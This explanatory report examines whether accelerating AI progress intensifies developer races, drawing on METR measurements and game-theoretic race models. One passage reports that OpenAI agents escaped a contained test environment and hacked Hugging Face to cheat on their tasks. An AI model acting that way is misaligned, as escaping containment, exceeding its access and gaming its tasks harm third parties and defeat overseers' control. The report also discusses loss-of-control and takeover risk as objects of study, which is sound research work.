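# Does faster AI progress intensify races, and how much effort should go to rare AI catastrophes?

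## The two questions and the terms they use

A few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and each gains customers, investors and political influence by staying ahead of the others. That competition raises two questions. One is whether faster progress in a powerful technology makes rival developers race harder and so raises the risk of disaster. The other is how governments, companies and donors should divide their effort between disasters AI might cause and damage it already causes.

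A simple case shows how the two questions are connected. Suppose a developer's best system is three months ahead of its nearest rival's, and thorough safety tests take two months. If the developer runs the tests while the rival keeps working, its lead shrinks to one month. If it skips them, it keeps the full lead but may release a system with a dangerous fault that the tests would have caught. A government, meanwhile, has to decide how much to spend on inspectors, sturdier hospitals and power grids, and plans for shutting systems down, in case the developer chooses wrongly. It needs to guess what the developer will do to set that amount, and the developer's choice may depend on how close the rival is. The rivalry also affects how much safety spending achieves, since a testing team with two months will usually find faults that the same team would miss in two weeks.

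### Speed, rivalry and risk

Speed, rivalry and danger are separate quantities, but people arguing about AI often treat them as one. That makes it impossible to answer whether faster AI progress intensifies races.

Speed is the rate at which the most advanced AI systems improve. A *capability acceleration* is an increase in that rate, so fast but steady progress does not count as one.

A *race* is a contest in which developers gain from arriving first and can move faster by taking less care. Both conditions must hold, so two companies whose safety tests take no time may compete fiercely without racing in this sense. The intensity of the rivalry, or *racing pressure*, is how much a developer gains by speeding up, given what its rivals do.

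In this report, a *catastrophe* is a disaster that kills very many people or ends human control over AI. Philosophers often use a stricter term, *existential risk*. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers only the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent, drastic loss of its future potential. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but probably wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition.

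Each quantity can change while the others stay the same. A state laboratory with a monopoly on AI would speed up if its staff found a cheaper way to train models, but it would have nobody to race. Racing pressure can rise without any gain in speed. If two developers depend on one chip factory that already runs at full capacity, a bigger prize for the winner makes them bid more for the chips, but the factory still makes the same number. The probability of catastrophe can fall while speed and rivalry stay the same, for instance if health services stock a vaccine against a virus that somebody might design with AI's help.

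### How fast AI is advancing

The racing question matters now because several measurements from 2026 point to faster progress. The most direct is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let METR's researchers examine internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen employees. The blogger thezvi quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), has grown since October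 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays two more of METR's cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

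One company's pace can also differ from the field's. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without that ability have gained only 6 points a year. So the index shows a faster pace since reasoning models arrived and no clear second acceleration in 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible gain to the company catching up from behind. That would not be an acceleration in capabilities, because the most advanced systems would be improving no faster than before. But METR also counted models that Anthropic had not yet released, which a public index cannot include,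 so both findings may be right.

METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 130.8 days for models since 2023, compared with every 196.5 days for the whole series, which starts in 2019. The main problem with the measure is that the newest models solve nearly all the tasks in the set. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, METR's estimate ranges from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months could be a statistical artefact.

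A second objection, made by Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that a model which fails half the time is not a reliable worker. More test problems of the same kind would not resolve this. Records from inside the companies give the objection some support. Naam finds that models succeed 80% of the time only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he adjusted upward, and about nine minutes at Google. The task lengths that forecasters derive from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. This does not show that progress is slow, because models can be unreliable and still improve quickly. It does mean that "twice as fast" describes performance on tidy, checkable problems much better than it describes the work of a research laboratory.

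A *lead* is the distance between the first developer and the next, measured in either months or capability. On the Epoch scale, a lead of 3.5 points equals three months when the field advances 14 points a year. If the whole field advanced 28 points a year, the same 3.5-point lead would equal six and a half weeks, and the developer in the opening case could no longer finish two months of tests before its rival caught up.

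### What drives the speed

Faster AI progress may intensify rivalry, but rivalry can just as well keep progress fast. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the American government to support international work on tools for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side would be better off if both held back but neither dares to do so first. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to slow down, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion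 dollars and investors do not reward delay.

If racing speeds up AI progress, it most likely does so through spending, as companies spend more because their rivals do. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that heavier spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, is not the cause. The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing any faster. The difference still matters for policy, because an acceleration that comes from AI tools could continue even if the rivalry eased, whereas one that comes from competitive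 spending might not.

Rivalry can also affect risk in ways that don't depend on the speed of AI progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A company with no competitors would have had less reason to make them.

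### Putting numbers on a disaster

A government needs a few terms from risk analysis to compare a possible catastrophe with other claims on its budget. The figures below are invented.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. This is slightly less than 10% because each year's 1% applies only if no catastrophe occurred in the earlier years.

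Bostrom distinguishes between state risk and step risk. *State risk* accumulates for as long as a dangerous capability exists. If criminals can use AI to design a virus, and they have a 1% chance of succeeding each year until defences are ready, the total risk is 4.9% over five years and 9.6% over ten. *Step risk* comes with each advance to a new capability level. If each new generation of models has a 2% chance of escaping control when its developer first switches it on, five generations carry a total risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, whether they arrive over two years or twenty. A change in the speed of AI progress may therefore affect the two kinds of risk differently.

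*Expected loss* is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Suppose that, for the developer with the three-month lead, skipping the tests raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, and that a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in damage. Skipping the tests then raises the expected loss from $100 billion to $200 billion. A government emergency plan that would halve the damage would be worth $50 billion if the developer runs its tests and $100 billion if it does not.

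*Marginal return* is the reduction in expected loss from the next unit of money or work. Suppose the first billion dollars of safety research cuts the probability of that $10 trillion disaster from 2% to 1.5%, which is worth $50 billion. The second billion cuts it from 1.5% to 1.4%, which is worth $10 billion. If a billion dollars spent against AI-assisted fraud would prevent $12 billion of losses, a planner who cares only about expected loss would spend the first billion on safety research and the next on fraud, even though the catastrophe remains a much larger threat.

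*Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already cause, including fraud, discrimination and abusive imagery. *Preparedness* is the work people do before a disaster to prevent it, detect it early, limit it and recover from it. Much of what planners know about rare disasters comes from *near misses*, events that could have caused a disaster but did not. A possible near miss occurred in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's software agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Martin writes that OpenAI had effectively lost control of its technology. The break-in was a present harm to Hugging Face. Whether it was also a near miss depends on how much worse it could plausibly have become, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about that.

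### The dispute over "rare"

Disaster planners use the term *rare high-impact risk* for a hazard, such as a large flood or a reactor meltdown, that they judge unlikely in a given period but extremely damaging if it happens. People disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is rare in this sense, and their estimates of its probability differ enormously. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Martin reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed him. thezvi goes further and thinks that if AI systems take over their own development as soon as the trend suggests, the likely result is that everyone dies, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may intervene. Marcus, by contrast, sees no evidence in METR's chart of an important step towards broad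 superintelligence.

People disagree about whether AI catastrophes are rare partly because they consider different periods. A hazard rate of 2% a year makes catastrophe unlikely in any single year, but over thirty years it adds up to a 45% chance. Two people can therefore agree on the hazard rate while one calls catastrophe rare and the other calls it likely. Different periods don't explain the whole disagreement, however. For a catastrophe to be as likely as not within four years, the hazard rate would have to be about 16% a year, and no choice of period reconciles that rate with a belief that the danger is remote.

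## Why rival developers trade safety for speed

Game theorists have written several simple models of how much care a developer takes when it has a close rival. The probabilities in these models are illustrations, so they cannot be used to estimate how dangerous the real competition is. But the models can help identify which features of a race make developers take risks, and which findings depend on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

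### Two teams and one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster, defined as an outcome that leaves every team with nothing, with probability 1 − s.

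A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. If enmity is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The stronger one has a capability lead of Δ. It would like to be as safe as possible, but every precaution lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. How safe it can afford to be depends on what the laggard would gain by overtaking:

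- If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), since the leader's AI works with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e.
- To win, the laggard has to make up for its lower capability by taking less care. Its own safety level must fall just below s − Δ, and because it values its own success at 1, that is also its expected payoff.
- Overtaking is therefore not worth it if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

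The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The laggard keeps its safety level at s − Δ, so it would win if the leader took any more care. This is a *Nash equilibrium* because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a capability lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, giving it an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. If enmity rises to 1 with the same lead, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader wins in both cases and the laggard never builds anything, but the leader gives up most of its safety to stay ahead.

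A capability lead of 1 on this scale is just enough to allow complete safety. The developer in the opening case was three months ahead and needed two months for its tests. If two months count as one unit, its lead was 1.5, so it could run every test at any level of enmity. With a lead of one month, or 0.5, and an enmity of 1, its safety level would be only 0.5.

### More rivals and more knowledge

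To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill decides the race and that skimping on safety gains a team little. They also vary what the teams know. Teams may know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, which is roughly the position of researchers who have no idea how hard a problem is. For a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

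| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the danger in every row. When capabilities are public, this is because adding teams shrinks the average gap between the best team and the next. In this example the gap falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions before losing its lead. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team's precautions help only if it wins, and each of five equal teams is less likely to win than each of two.

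Knowing where rivals stand raises the danger because two teams that know they are level also know that a small cut in safety would decide the race. A team that cannot see its position does not know whether cutting corners would change the result. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks but seldom win. Adding teams can then reduce the danger, contrary to the usual rule, because with enough teams a weak and reckless winner becomes very unlikely. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams with this knowledge to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

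The finding about knowledge is less secure because it assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where luck also affects who wins. They call a race more *decisive* if a small lead in performance does more to raise the chance of winning. States that learn about each other may discover that they are close and cut corners, as before, or that they are far apart and compete less. Unless the race is highly decisive, the second effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

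*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of that work, shows roughly where the switch occurs. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness exceeded about 6. At that value, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, whereas in the original model it always wins. The draft suggests that the AI race would be decisive if progress came mainly from applying more computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knew which methods would work. Developers can use benchmarks to see roughly where their rivals' released models stand, but unreleased models stay secret, so the real competition probably lies between the public and private cases.

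### When a laggard gives up

In the original model, a close race is always more dangerous than a lopsided one if capabilities are public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this depends on how the laggard responds to being behind. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better.

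If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance even by cutting corners, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous than a lopsided one. But if enmity is high and the laggard is within reach of the leader, it uses the risky technology because that is its only chance of winning. Catching up then reduces the danger. A government that slows a rival down may therefore make it either give up or take more risks, depending on how far behind the rival ends up.

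In the same model, safety research lowers the risk of each version of a technology, but it can also lead states to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and at intermediate levels of safety it can cancel or outweigh the benefit. Beyond a certain level, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it would be for AI.

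### The same resources, split among more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team brings its own capability, so a larger field also has more talent and money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, separate the effect of more competitors from the effect of more resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom", their term for an existential disaster. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share of its portion on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*,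 also finds that each lab races harder when it has more rivals, as long as the industry's total hazard does not depend on the number of labs.

When the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

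In a hypothetical race, four equal firms compete for a prize worth 10. The chance of doom is 20%, and each firm would lose 100 from it. A firm in the race expects to lose 20 from doom and gain 2 from a one-in-four chance of winning if doom is avoided, for a net payoff of −18. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue expects −20 if the chance of doom stays the same. It benefits from leaving only if its departure lowers the chance of doom by more than two percentage points.

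Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. Below it, firms put enough of the extra money or computing power into safety to lower the chance that AGI ends in doom, while above it that chance rises. This may be because firms in a small market expect to gain from AGI and want to protect that gain, while firms in a crowded one mostly want to avoid losing to a rival. A government that restricts access to AI chips could therefore make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous. The cutoff depends on the size of the prize and the probability of doom, and people disagree about both, so nobody can say with confidence which side of it today's industry is on.

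### A loss that everyone shares

It is natural to expect that a large enough disaster would stop such a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, argues that it would not. Tan uses a *preemption game*, in which each player decides when to act and gains by acting just before the other. Two players can deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. It stays under control with probability π, and otherwise it causes a ruin that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

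- for the player that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other player, −(1 − π)D

Both lines include the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs $8 billion, the chance of controlling the AGI is 80%, and ruin would cost each player $100 billion. Going first is better than going second once the AGI is worth more than $10 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only above $35 billion. If the AGI is worth $20 billion, the first player expects to lose $12 billion and the other expects to lose $20 billion, so both hurry to deploy first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If ruin cost $1 trillion, the upper threshold would rise to $260 billion while the lower one stayed at $10 billion, so a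 worse disaster would widen the region.

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds back avoids the cost of war. With the same figures, a first strike would have to be worth more than $35 billion, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

The incentive is even stronger for a player that believes it is more careful than its rival. If it expects to have an 80% chance of keeping control and its rival only 75%, going first seems to prevent $5 billion of expected damage, and its threshold falls from $10 billion to $3.75 billion. For this player, a worse potential disaster is a reason to act sooner. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who have all justified competing by citing the danger of leaving the field to others.

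The weak point in Tan's argument is its assumption that the rival will deploy at the same moment, and with the same chance of control, whatever the first player does. If waiting led the rival to spend longer on safety research, the loss would no longer cancel out. In the $20 billion example, waiting would be the better choice if it cut the chance of ruin from 20% to below 12%. With a loss of $1 trillion, a cut to just under 19.2% would be enough. So if waiting has even a small effect on the rival's safety, the prospect of a larger disaster does deter deployment.

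Tan contrasts the paper with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. Players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. Which model fits AI better depends on whether developers and governments still respond to one another's restraint.

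### Where the assumptions may fail

In most of these models, each developer chooses once. Real developers can watch a rival for months and adjust, so single-choice models leave out rewards for restraint and retaliation for cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms set their speed at every date and find that pacing can then be an equilibrium, although racing can remain one too.

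The effect of adding rivals depends heavily on the assumption of a single winner. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that every developer ends up with a product, that the products compete, and that the least safe one sets the risk for everybody. In this model, a lone developer is still the safest case, but two competitors are the most dangerous number. Adding more reduces recklessness because each has less influence on who wins. Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which reaches the opposite conclusion about larger fields, so the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions. The 2025 result also requires a fairly small prize. Polborn's formula implies that a third competitor eases the pressure only if the keenest player would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

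Several surviving developers are not necessarily safer than one winner. In the 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, and the more they matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. This is because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because each side starts to rely on the other's care. But developers hurry less when second place is valuable. In Tan's model, letting the second player keep a quarter of the AGI's value doubles the threshold for deployment from $10 billion to $20 billion. The AI market currently looks closer to this case than to winner-takes-all, since investors value both Anthropic and OpenAI very highly. That could change if one company's AI began to improve itself quickly enough to turn a small capability lead into a permanent one.

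All the models of racing above also assume that safety slows developers down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the work of Armstrong and colleagues, says explicitly that this is because higher safety standards are costly. The assumption is reasonable for long tests before a release, but less so for checks that find faults early, because a developer that catches a problem in a small experiment may avoid repeating an expensive training run. Companies would make such checks for commercial reasons alone, and a race gives them no reason to stop. The models therefore apply to precautions beyond those that companies would take for commercial reasons.

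The risk of disaster depends heavily on how much those further precautions slow a team down. For two teams with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67% chance of disaster when μ is 1, 42% when it is 2, and about 10% when it is 10. In the last case, the average capability lead is more than three times the progress a team gives up for complete safety, so the leader can usually take every precaution and stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards kinds of AI for which cutting corners gains little, though they doubt that anyone can do much about this, because the technology largely determines how much skill matters.

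## What faster progress does to the pressure to race

Faster AI progress can give a leading developer more, less or the same room for safety, depending mostly on how its lead in months changes and whether safety work speeds up too. Faster progress can also change how much a lead is worth, and so how hard developers compete for one.

### Doubling the pace in the two-team model

The model by Armstrong and colleagues does not include the speed of AI progress. The calculation below adds it, but it is not from their paper and its figures are invented.

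When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by enmity, on a scale where complete safety uses up a lead of exactly 1. Suppose enmity is 1, both developers gain 10 points of capability a month, and the leader is one month, or 10 points, ahead. If complete safety uses up 20 points, the leader can reach only half of it, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Now the pace doubles to 20 points a month. If the leader is still one month ahead, its capability lead has doubled to 20 points. But the price of safety may have risen as well:

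- Some precautions cost a fixed amount of capability. A developer might remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, which makes the model worse at certain tasks by the same amount however fast the field moves. Complete safety still costs 20 points, so the leader can now pay for all of it.
- Other precautions take calendar time. Two months of tests used to cost 20 points of progress and now cost 40, so the leader can still afford only half.

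The chance of disaster in each case is:

| Pace and lead in months | Capability lead | If safety costs 20 points | If safety takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a month, one month ahead | 10 points | 50% | 50% |
| 20 points a month, one month ahead | 20 points | 0% | 50% |
| 20 points a month, half a month ahead | 10 points | 50% | 75% |

If safety work takes calendar time, the leader's safety level does not depend directly on the pace of AI progress. It equals the leader's lead in months divided by the product of enmity and the number of months that complete safety takes. Faster progress then reduces safety only if it shortens the lead in months, and AI tools that halved the time needed for safety testing would offset a halving of that lead.

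The usual case for slowing AI development assumes that safety work takes calendar time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

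It is harder to establish whether leads are getting shorter. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader rose 2.4 times, so large companies releasing more models does not fully explain the crowding.

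If progress also sped up over those two years, leads measured in months probably shrank by more than the ratings suggest. But the two-team model depends on the gap between the best developer and the next, which these figures do not measure. The ratings also leave out unreleased models, and voters may struggle to tell strong models apart on everyday questions.

### When developers choose their own speed

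The calculation above takes the pace as given, whereas Gan's model lets each developer choose it. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal labs go through this period, each doubling its computing power every six months.

At full speed, a lab uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Labs can change the share for capability research, but the safety share stays at 5%. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the pace. This research also becomes ten times as productive over the period because better models help more, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

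Safety knowledge, S, grows at a rate of σ × y(s), where s is the safety share and y(s) equals 1 when that share is 5%. Gan sets σ at 0.086 a month, so a year of research adds about 1.03 units. The hazard rate depends on capability, F, and on the pace at which capability rises:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e⁻ˢ (here the exponent is safety knowledge, S)

The term with h is state risk and the term with k is step risk. A year's worth of safety knowledge cuts both to about 36% of what they would otherwise be at every later capability level. Slowing down therefore lowers later risk by giving safety knowledge time to grow, but it also adds months of exposure to state risk.

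Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the *value of a month*. It measures how much the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. At full speed the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The value of a month is 8.3%, so one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083 and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

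A lab accepts the delay only if the value of a month exceeds a hurdle. For three racing labs the hurdle has three parts:

- **Discounting** adds 0.25% a month, because a lab prefers to have its profits sooner.
- **The hazard each lab ignores** adds 0.50%. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, but a lab that speeds up counts only the risk to its own business.
- **The contest for the prize** adds 7.5%. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's total value. A head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

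The hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π is the prize's share of industry value. With three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

A common rule sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint profit. The hurdle is then only 0.25%, because some lab will win the prize whatever the pace.

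| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Racing is more dangerous than a common rule because labs are in a contest and because they don't count all the hazard their own research adds. The share of the extra danger due to the contest depends on which of these is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from a common rule, or 91% of the gap. If labs first count all the hazard they add, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share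 over the two orders is 65%.

The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. Once it counts the full danger, its hurdle drops from 8.25% to 2.75%.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the code under Gan's direction. The paper's inputs are scenario assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats 75% as the top of a range. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 44% on average.

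Gan also assumes the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, setting it at whatever value makes the labs choose a 50% research share. The model therefore cannot prove that labs race because of a prize. It does show that impatience and ignored hazard alone would be far too weak to explain such a pace, since together they supply only 0.75 percentage points of an 8.25% hurdle.

The 69-month figure is the least believable. It assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while labs spend almost none of it on better models. By the end, each lab would have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start, and it is hard to see why investors would pay for it. The model also ignores revenue from customers during the takeoff period, which a real company would lose if it moved computing power from customers to research. The rule that limits delay to 12 months depends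 less on these assumptions and still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

### What a shorter takeoff does to the race

Gan also varies the length of the takeoff period, and in this model faster progress makes rivals race harder. If the strength of the contest stays the same, labs choose a research share of 33% when a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months and 50% when it lasts 18 months. When it lasts 12 or 9 months, they choose 95%, the most the model allows.

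They do so because delay becomes less attractive. A nine-month takeoff carries the same total danger as an 18-month one in half the time, so each extra month at a given capability level is more dangerous. At a 50% research share, the extra safety knowledge from a month of delay is worth about 11% in either takeoff. But the extra exposure subtracts 6.4% in the shorter takeoff and only 2.6% in the longer one. The net value of a month of delay therefore falls from about 8% to less than 5%, well below the hurdle.

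When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, labs don't settle at a 50% research share, however strong the contest between them. In a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16% and falls at higher shares, so a lab that is already going fast has less reason to hold back. If its rivals choose 50%, it does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can than by matching them.

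The chance of catastrophe under racing rises from 66% with a 36-month takeoff to 75% with 18 months and 79% with 12, then falls to 77% with nine. These differences come from how hard the labs race. Gan resets the hazard for each takeoff length so that a 50% research share always gives a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the comparison cannot show whether a shorter takeoff is more dangerous in itself.

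Better safety research doesn't fully solve the problem. If a month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe at the old pace falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising their research share to 61%, which brings the chance back up to 66%.

### Whether an early lead compounds

In Gan's model, no racing lab gets ahead of the others, because in equilibrium they all choose the same speed. Many people expect a gap to open once AI does most AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the best available AI would then determine the speed of further progress, so even a small lead would keep growing until it became insurmountable.

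Faster progress widens the leader's capability lead even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly three months later. When both are advancing by 14 points a year on the Epoch scale, the leader is 3.5 points ahead. If AI systems doing AI research raise the pace to 28 points a year and then to 56, the lead grows to 7 points and then 14, but the follower is still three months behind.

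The lead grows in months only if the leader gains something that the follower does not get three months later. Money is one possibility. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. A leader might also use a brief but very large capability lead to obstruct its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power.

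How large the capability lead becomes depends on whether AI can keep raising the pace by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress continues to speed up even if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. In their model, it occurs if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
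- The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch index for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.
- The effect of capability on research is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. This quantity is the least certain.

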